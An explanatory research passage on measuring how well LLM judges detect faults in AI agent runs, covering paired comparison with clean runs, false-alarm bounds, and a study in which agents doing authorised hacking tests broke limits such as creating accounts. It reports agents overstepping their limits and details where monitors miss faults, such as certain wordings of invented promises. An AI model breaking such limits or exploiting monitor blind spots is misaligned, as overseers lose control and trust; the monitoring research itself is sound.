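Without clean runs for comparison, a judge's hit rate can be mistaken for evidence that it detects faults. In August, when Mohammadi's judge saw only the request and the reply, it had hit rates of 34% to 76% on four types of fault that it couldn't have detected, because they left the reply unchanged.

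The judge was reacting to the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full-price refund and 10 of 16 in which the order had already been refunded, but none of the 50 in which the agent correctly passed the case to a human for other reasons. A fault that Mohammadi could insert only into refund cases got a high hit rate because the judge flagged many of those cases even without the fault.

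Mohammadi's paired measure removes this effect:

paired discrimination = average of (flag on altered copy − flag on clean run)

The judge flagged no faults of any of the four types. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

A judge that raises no false alarms on 100 clean runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of real runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of this judge's flags would be correct. Getting the upper limit below 1% would take about 370 clean runs without a false alarm.

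The result also didn't extend to other faults. In a fifth type, the agent added an invented promise to its reply. The judge that checked each step flagged all eight cases with one wording but only one of the 42 cases with the other three wordings. It would have scored 100% on a test that used only the first wording, so a test needs several examples of each kind of departure.

### Calibrating a judge on real runs

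Artificial departures may be easier to detect than real ones. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk, 13 of the 60 runs had faults that the automatic checks could detect, and in all 13 the model stopped too early. The judge that checked each step caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 artificial early stops. A developer should therefore also measure the judge's error rates on real runs.

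A good example is *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), in which agents carried out authorised hacking tests with up to 100 tool calls, under limits such as "do not create a new account". Agents could obtain a secret code only by breaking a limit, so submitting the code proved a violation. For the remaining runs, a Claude Sonnet 5 judge searched the log, using up to 30 tool calls. To report a violation, the judge had to cite a specific call and the rule that call broke.

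Caldwell and colleagues first compared the judge with five human annotators on 100 runs. The annotators had labelled every tool call, and a run counted as a violation if most of them had marked at least one call. The judge caught all 74 violating runs but also flagged 9 of the 26 adherent ones, a false-alarm rate of 35%. Eight of those nine had also been flagged by one or two annotators. Judging cost $0.23 per run on average.

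These runs had been available during the judge's development, so its results on them might not hold for new runs. An expert then labelled 100 runs from the main experiment without knowing the judge's verdict or which model the agent used. The expert found violations in 36 of the 50 runs the judge had flagged and in none of the other 50.

The judge had flagged 14 of the 64 adherent runs in this sample, a false-alarm rate of 22%. But the sample overrepresented flagged runs, which made up only 27% of all the runs the judge reviewed. Adjusting for this lowers the rate to 9.5%.

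The result of the flag-rate correction depends heavily on using the right false-alarm rate. The judge flagged 22.7% of the Opus 4.8 runs it reviewed. With the first false-alarm rate, 35%, the correction would give a negative number of violations. With 9.5%, it raises the estimated share of Opus runs that stayed within the limits from 70.0% to 77.4%.

The hit rate of 36 out of 36 is uncertain because the expert read only 50 of the 882 runs the judge didn't flag, which is where any missed violations would be. The expert found none in those 50, but about 7% of the unflagged runs could still contain violations, which would mean 63 were missed. The judge's true hit rate could then be as low as 79%.

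The audit also gives one set of error rates for runs of all lengths, but Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may depend on length. A developer who needs error rates for 400-step runs therefore has to audit runs of that length.
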